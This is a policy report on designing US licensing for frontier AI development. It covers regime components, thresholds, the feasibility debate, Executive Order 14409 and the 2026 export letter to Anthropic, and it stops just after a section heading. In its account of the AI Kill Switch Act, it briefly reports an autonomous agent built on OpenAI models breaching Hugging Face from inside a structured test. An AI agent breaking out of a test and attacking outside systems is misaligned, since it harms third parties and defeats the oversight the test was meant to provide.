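# How governments build licensing regimes for advanced AI development, and in what order

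## What a licensing regime consists of and where AI licensing stands

A licensing regime makes an activity unlawful for anyone without official permission, called a license. Governments license banks, airlines, power plants and drug makers, and since 2023 researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed doing the same for advanced AI. A license usually comes with conditions, and the authority that grants it can suspend or revoke it. For AI, a license might cover training a very capable model, releasing it to the public, or both. It would mostly concern frontier developers, the handful of companies whose models are at or near the highest level of capability.

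As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a license to train an AI model. If Congress decides to require one, the government will have to find out who is training which models, write standards and hire reviewers before it can grant the first license. Some of these tasks cannot begin until others are finished.

### License, registration, notification and certification

In debates about AI these four words often stand in for one another, though they give a government very different amounts of control.

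Someone who drives without a license breaks the law even if they drive perfectly, because the offense is acting without permission. Registration is a duty to tell an authority who one is and what one does, without having to wait for its approval. The owner of a new café in England, for example, must register with the local council, which cannot refuse. Notification is narrower, covering one particular event or plan, as when an employer reports a serious injury at work. Certification is a statement by a qualified checker that a product or person meets a standard, such as a testing laboratory's safety mark on a toaster. A certificate does not itself give permission to do anything, but a law can require one before a product is sold.

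Official names don't always match these distinctions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections. With these requirements, "registration" works much like a license. A useful question about any AI proposal is therefore whether an official can refuse before the developer acts.

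### The parts of a regime and their order

A working regime has about eight parts, and most of them depend on at least one other.

| Part | What it is for | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fixes which developers, models or activities the rules cover | Enough knowledge of the industry to draw a line |
| Legal power | Makes the activity unlawful without permission | A scope, at least in rough form |
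| Agency | Receives applications and decides them | Legal power, money and staff |
| Register | Lists developers and what they are doing | A scope, and an office to receive the filings |
| Standards | Set out what an applicant must show | Power to make them binding, and reliable test methods |
| Review | Compares each application with the standards | Standards and expert reviewers |
| Inspection | Checks that license holders keep to their conditions | A right of entry, and conditions to check against |
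| Penalties | Make it costly to ignore the rules | A duty in force that developers are able to meet |

The longest chain of dependent steps runs from legal power to an agency, binding standards, review, and the first license. Project planners call this the critical path because it sets the earliest possible finish, however fast the other work goes. Some work can begin without waiting for these steps. Developing tests for dangerous capabilities doesn't require a statute, for example, so a government that waits for one before funding them adds the development time to the schedule.

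Some steps near the top of the table also depend on each other. A legislature needs information about the industry to set a sensible scope, but an authority can't compel developers to hand over information until a law says which developers it covers. The practical solution seems to be to start with a crude scope, which officials refine as filings come in. Anderljung and colleagues suggest roughly this approach, beginning with models trained on a very large amount of computation and adjusting later.

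Penalties cause trouble if they take effect before the agency can issue licenses. If a law bans unlicensed training from its first day but the agency has no standards or reviewers, even a good application cannot get a developer a license. Every developer must then stop training or break the law, so the legislature has in effect imposed a halt, whether or not it meant to.

### Training compute, model weights and rulemaking

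Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and by the running time. Thirty thousand chips that each average 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the total includes both the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). Compute is only a proxy for danger, though. As Anderljung and colleagues point out, better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model, so a fixed threshold will miss more of these models over time.

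Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. An authority could withdraw a developer's license after a leak like that, but it could not recover the copies. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and these models are called open-weight models.

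US agencies usually make binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a draft, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule that responds to the main objections. This lets outsiders catch mistakes, but it is slow, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency doesn't adequately address serious comments. So when a statute requires an agency to set standards, the agency usually starts by publishing a draft and inviting comments.

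### The 2023 proposal and two ways to go wrong

*Frontier AI Regulation* is an early, full statement of the case for AI licensing. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They proposed three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to secure compliance. The compliance options were increasingly strict, from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority with powers to fine, and then to requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially to develop one.

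The case for a license is that a licensing authority can refuse permission beforehand, whereas a supervisory authority punishes a breach after it has happened. The case for licensing development as well as release is that things can go wrong before release, because thieves can steal a model, employees can leak it, and the developer may already be using it internally. There are precedents for requiring permission at that stage. For example, experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate even for test flights.

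*Frontier AI Regulation* said that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it could overburden developers of 2023 systems. In a shorter summary under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed as an open question whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now". They also called suspicion of the industry co-authors healthy. That seems right, since the full paper concedes that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and some of its authors worked for them.

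Acting after the harm is one of two opposite errors a government can make, and a bill from the summer of 2026 illustrates it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it would not create a license. It covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

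The opposite error is to impose duties that no institution can yet administer. Anderljung and colleagues warned that early rules may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that an agency with too few experts will depend on companies for information, which makes regulatory capture more likely and weakens enforcement. Reviewers who cannot judge an application can approve it on trust or leave it undecided while the backlog grows. Avoiding one error can easily mean committing the other, but preparatory work helps with both. Trained staff, a register and tested evaluation methods shorten the wait for real oversight and make the eventual duties workable. They keep some of their value even if Congress never requires a license.

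### The position in December 2026

Licensing fell out of favor after 2023 and has recently regained support. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but the federal government then became worried about overregulation and actively opposed state rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and third-party audits before release and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

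Federal policy remains voluntary. In June 2026, Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call that an executive order had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and built largely around internal and external auditors.

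Congress has several competing proposals and, according to AP, no clear consensus. The closest to a license is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But the administration's reviews are officially voluntary, so that description seems accurate only if developers feel unable to decline them.

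Two other proposals share much of MONITOR's structure, including a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models. Sara Jacobs's office published an outline of one, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Developers would have to meet government standards, so the effect could come close to licensing. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act, which is being revised, is the least prescriptive. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave testing to independent verification organizations, private bodies that check a developer's safety measures.

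Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies rather than models. Under the plan described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. The plan is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill. It does not yet define "AI company", so it lacks a scope, the first part any regime needs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists another proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

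States have gone further than Congress but have stopped short of licensing. Tam's summary of the new requirements, *United States*, reports that California's duties to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents took effect in January 2026, that New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws create public commitments that a state can hold a developer to, but none of them makes a developer wait for permission. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Not every state is moving toward stricter law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices in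 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original.

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models without requiring a license. China requires providers of public generative AI services to file with the authorities before release, which in practice is closer to asking permission.

What the US does next depends on the Congress elected in November 2026, which sits from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic legislation, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves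 us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted in favor, a licensing bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans to override a veto.

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably reach the first number, but that the second would be pretty hard to reach. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, have better odds. Neither is a license, but incident reports would give a future licensing agency some of the information it needs to write its standards.

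## Deciding what needs a license when the product can be copied

A licensing law has to name what needs permission. For a power plant this is easy, because the plant stays in one place and closing it ends the activity. An advanced AI model is trained for months in a data center full of chips, and the result is a file that can be copied. Legislators could require a license for the data center, the training run, the finished model, its release, or the company behind all four. Their choice determines how early an official can refuse permission and how many applicants the new agency will have.

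### Five things a license could cover

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides AI development into three stages that could each require a license. In his example, based on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI at the time, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where training takes place, and OpenAI would need one license to train a frontier model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith also allows for simpler versions, such as a single deployment license that an agency would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely.

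Governments could license the product, as they do with drugs, or the company, as they do with banks. The counts of licensees in this comparison are rough and depend on where lawmakers set the threshold.

| What needs a license | What an inspector can observe | When a refusal still works | How many licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Buildings, chips, power use, physical security | Before any training at the site | A few large operators, or a great many small ones if the size limit is low |
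| Training run | Planned and actual computing, security, interim test results | Before the run, or partway through it | A handful of developers, some with several runs a year |
| Finished model | Behavior in tests | After training, when a thief could already copy it | One application per model, plus modified versions |
| Release | Test results, safeguards, who will get access | Until the weights are public | Developers, and possibly firms that build on their models |
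| Company | Staff, spending, security, internal use of models | At any time | Perhaps five to ten in the US |

Data centers are the easiest of these to inspect, since a large one is hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. But an inspector who sees busy chips can't easily tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one, and Barnett writes that governments still need to develop reliable ways to tell the difference. The size cutoff also matters a great deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. One would license or monitor any cluster above 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two others start at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 such chips.

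A license for the training run gives the state its earliest chance to stop a particular model. But officials have no model to test yet and must judge the developer's plan: how much computing it will use, how it will protect the weights, and what it will do if a test goes badly. Smith would require tests at regular intervals during training, which would give an agency grounds to halt the run.

Licensing the finished model would work like drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. A firm must run tests before it takes the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator's power to refuse improves the tests, because firms test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely when a product's approval is at stake.

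This works for drugs partly because of conditions that AI doesn't yet meet. A drug is a particular molecule, the same in every pill. A company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, so the agency learns of human trials as they happen. Researchers know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. A new medicine is also hard to sell in secret, because doctors prescribe it and insurers pay for it. With AI, anyone who has a model's weights can alter it through further training, and software built around a model can give it new abilities. It is therefore unclear which changes create a new product that needs a new approval. Testers also lack established warning signs for catastrophic harm. Carpenter and Ezell rank this among the greatest obstacles, along with enforcement, though they think better testing methods and experience with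 lighter rules could overcome some of these problems.

Smith would not rely on a deployment license alone, because an AI model is worth stealing even before anyone approves it. A drug that fails its trials, by contrast, poses no threat while it goes unused.

Releases are easy to notice, and the federal government may already control AI at this stage. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, even though its reviews are officially voluntary. The effect of a license at this stage depends on how the company releases the model. If the company sells access to a model on its own servers, an agency can later order it to shut the service down, but an agency can't recall published weights that others may already have copied.

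### Licensing the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier. The proposal leaves open whether the duties would be light disclosure rules or something closer to the operating licenses and constant inspections of nuclear plants.

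Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is based on risks that don't belong to any single model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, let a foreign state steal a training method more valuable than any one set of weights, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Rules for individual models would not cover many of these risks, and officials would have to keep deciding when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the situation with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

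Companies could try to stay below the spending limit by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating linked companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer if smaller developers' models, well behind the frontier, could help people make biological weapons.

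An agency would also probably hesitate to revoke a company's license over one bad decision, because doing so would shut down services that millions of people use. The better design is probably to license the company and also require separate permission to start a very large training run or publish weights, the two steps that are hardest to undo. The agency would then have few applicants, and it could refuse permission for one of these steps without revoking the company's license.

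### Why an agency cannot recall a model

When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop selling it and the supply runs out. Model weights could stay in circulation after a withdrawal, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

Running a model also takes far less equipment than making it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but that a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. A government that could find every site capable of training such a model would still be unlikely to find every site capable of running it. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training, also takes little computing, typically less than 1% of the amount used in the original training,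 according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who downloads a licensed model can therefore turn it into one that no agency has reviewed.

Even a company willing to delete a model when ordered to would struggle to prove it had done so. Training creates many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save versions along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

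The US began regulating drugs in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from the market, and added review before sale only in the 1930s, as Carpenter and Ezell recount. A government could follow the same order for AI models that stay on a company's servers. This gradual approach would not work for open-weight models, because removing a model from the market achieves very little once people have copied it. For licensing to have much effect on these models, developers must need permission before release.

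Knowledge is harder still to license, because researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long advocated halting advanced AI development, suggests that governments could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He adds that this would fail if the researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. The number of people able to advance the frontier is still fairly small, so the idea is more practical than it sounds, but it would be an extraordinary thing to ask of people who have broken no law. A license can more reasonably require a company to guard its secrets and screen its staff.

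Withdrawing a license still has some force. It can close a hosted service and stop the company's next training run.

### Encryption export licensing in the 1990s

The US government has tried before to license something that people could copy for free. For much of the 1990s, it classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to send it abroad. Posting the software on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

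In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him but closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a printed book. The export rules didn't restrict printed books, so a reader overseas could buy one and scan the code back into a computer.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. A federal district judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking).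 The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post source code publicly as long as they notified the government. The case ended without a binding ruling from the appeals court, though another circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

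Export controls on AI model weights would face the same copying and commercial problems as the software rules. US software companies complained that those rules sent customers to foreign rivals, and developers of open-weight models now make the same complaint about restrictions on release.

The constitutional argument applies less clearly to AI. The Ninth Circuit panel limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers write and read partly to exchange ideas. Nobody reads model weights in that way, so a court might not treat them as speech at all. A license to run tens of thousands of chips for three months looks even less like a restriction on speech, and the chips are physical objects that an inspector can find. A license to publish weights is the most exposed to a challenge like Bernstein's. Congress could reduce the risk by including definite criteria, a deadline for each decision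 and a right of appeal, all of which the encryption rules lacked. If ARI is right that officials now block releases on unspecified criteria, writing that practice into law unchanged would invite the same objection.

### How a compute threshold erodes

A licensing law needs a test for who must apply. Most current laws use training compute. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but lets the developer argue otherwise. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it, and Maldonado finds no strong technical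 basis for it.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date faster the faster developers learn to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took C operations takes C / r^t after t years. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, the same capability takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations two years later. If it falls 6-fold a year, the capability takes 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, operations after the same two years.

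In the slower case, the compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about 25 months, and in the faster case after about 15. The true rate is uncertain, and the estimates Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the drop would take about seven months.

The problem already seems to exist with recent models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes training compute estimates and scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

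| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Index score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open weights) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

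On these estimates, the EU's threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. The American threshold covers only Grok 4, although Kimi K2.5 does about as well with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computing. The comparison is limited because Epoch labels two of the figures speculative and a general index is a poor measure of any particular dangerous skill. Some of the reduction in computing may also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. But a developer can just as easily use distillation to stay under a legal threshold.

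Computing used after training is a bigger problem for training-compute thresholds. A reasoning model gives better answers when it has more time to work on them, and the computing this takes doesn't count toward its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it surveys imposes any duty based on this later use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold.

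Even the count of training operations is open to dispute. A law would have to specify whether to include failed runs, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Developers near the threshold would have reason to prefer whichever answer kept them under it. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops on frontier AI rules, compare this with the US requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

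Meanwhile, the same threshold covers a growing number of unexceptional models. Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In Europe, Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that experts expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

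### Fixed, rolling and capability-based thresholds

An agency could be allowed to adjust the threshold, but its officials would first have to know whether to raise or lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. To keep covering the same capability, however, the threshold would have to fall. If an agency doubled it every year, it would reach 4 × 10^26 operations after two years. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, the capability that originally worried officials would by then need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations, 36 times less than the new threshold.

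The disagreement is about what the license is for. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge, whose abilities nobody yet knows, from models above a fixed level of risk. They favor regulating the cutting edge, mainly so that the government can anticipate future developments. A rising threshold suits that aim and keeps the agency's workload manageable. It also releases models from oversight once better ones overtake them. That is sensible if the older models have turned out to be harmless, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous even after better ones exist.

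Three of the plans in *How to Catch a GPU* would require licensing or monitoring above a certain amount of training compute. One sets the threshold at 10^22 operations and the other two at 10^25, a thousandfold difference.

Capability-based thresholds depend directly on what a model can do instead of on a proxy. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train and exempt a large but ordinary one. But developers couldn't use the definition to decide whether to apply before training, because the capabilities don't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

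A spending threshold like their $1 billion should need fewer updates, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology does. A company would also know well in advance that the law will apply to it. However, the threshold could miss a company that follows the leaders at much lower cost. At the chip speed assumed earlier for a 10^26 run, Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is about 4 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $8 million, compared with about $140 million for 10^26 operations. Failed experiments, staff and data would add a lot to both figures, but a company could plausibly build such a model while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

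These tests serve different purposes, so a law can use more than one. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses technical inputs, capability measures and the context of deployment as elements that drafters might include in a single definition. Toner and Fist describe one way to combine them, which is to define the covered models broadly and let developers exempt themselves by showing that their models don't warrant coverage. A licensing law could use spending or compute to determine who must apply before training, and test results to determine what happens next. The agency would also need the power to designate a model that falls below every numerical threshold but does badly in tests. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers are another way to fit duties to different kinds of developers.

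### The argument that licensing is infeasible

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject licensing altogether in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to monitor data centers for unlicensed training. As training became cheaper, it would have to monitor ever smaller data centers, which would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

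They wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model. The compute needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 384 chips and 60 days, which they estimate could cost less than $1 million. They conclude that a license limited to the most powerful models would gain "a few years" at most.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that licensing would concentrate power. If only a handful of companies could build the best models, a security flaw in one model would affect thousands of products at once. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere, because every employer would be using the same model. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and they could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan see the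 companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, and they would rather have many academics, companies and nonprofits building and examining advanced models.

Defenders of licensing can reply that the law doesn't have to police every model like Falcon. The largest training runs still need thousands of chips in large data centers, and Carpenter and Ezell note that computing providers may be able to detect runs on that scale even if the developer doesn't report them. A high threshold would also exempt small companies, which partly answers the concern about concentration. The concern about capture would remain, since the largest companies would still have the most contact with the agency and the most to gain from shaping its standards.

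The two sides are closer on the facts than they appear. Barnett supports strong restrictions, and his plan for lasting restraint includes monitored data centers, limits on some AI research and international inspections. These are roughly the powers that Kapoor and Narayanan predict a government would need. The two sides disagree about whether the danger justifies such powers, and evidence about training costs can't settle that.

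Evidence on how far open models trail the best closed ones can help estimate how much time a license would gain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimated average gaps of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities, the gap was longer, at six to seven months in October 2026. In 2025 Epoch also found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. The true delay may be longer than the general figures suggest, because *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

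Even if the four-month figure doubled to eight, it would be well short of a few years, so Kapoor and Narayanan were right about the direction and, if anything, overestimated the time. But Epoch measured these gaps without licensing in place. If open developers learn partly from the output of closed models, as distillation allows, then delaying a closed model's release could also delay its imitators, though nobody has tested how large that effect would be.

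Delaying attackers' access to a model by a few months could still help. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If defenders had a model that capable half a year before attackers did, they could use it to find and repair many flaws first. The same delay would help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and detection systems take longer to prepare than software updates.

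Licensing rules reduce competition most when they restrict open-weight releases, because independent researchers can examine these models and small companies can build on them without asking a large developer. Given the current gaps between developers, refusing to let a US company publish its weights might keep that level of capability out of general circulation for about half a year, or longer if foreign developers also held back. During that time, companies with closed models would have one less competitor.

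## Choosing a legal power that is fast enough and will last

Once a government has decided what needs a license, it needs a legal power to make the requirement binding. The US government has five instruments, listed here from fastest to slowest: an order or letter under an existing law, an executive order from the president to federal agencies, an interim final rule, an ordinary rule, and a new statute. The faster ones require fewer people to agree, so it also takes fewer people to remove them.

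In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the restriction eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before that letter, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days for two main jobs. One was to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was to design a voluntary framework for reviews before release. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give officials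 access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", and reads the clause as forbidding that approach. But the clause only stops agencies from treating this part of the order as a source of licensing power. It doesn't take away powers that Congress has given them in other laws.

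The order is also a weak basis for reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that reviews could miss important models if major developers declined to take part. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company whose review ran past 30 days could not use it to sue.

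### The export letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

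Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written the letter. As quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within Commerce, can use one to privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction.

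Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

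So the letter did create a license requirement in the strict sense, but only for foreigners' access to two models, which Americans could legally go on using. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it, so the letter also covered foreign users in the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and disabled both models within hours for everyone, including Americans, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

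BIS could act this quickly because few people had to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that such letters don't need their formal sign-off (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter contained no details outsiders could use to check.

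Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On June 30 he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

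Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including one to detect and address security problems proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It also promises staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common voluntary standard for the industry. These commitments closely resemble license conditions, but officials had negotiated them in private with one company, and other developers could not know whether the same terms would apply to them.

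### Doubts about the letter's legality

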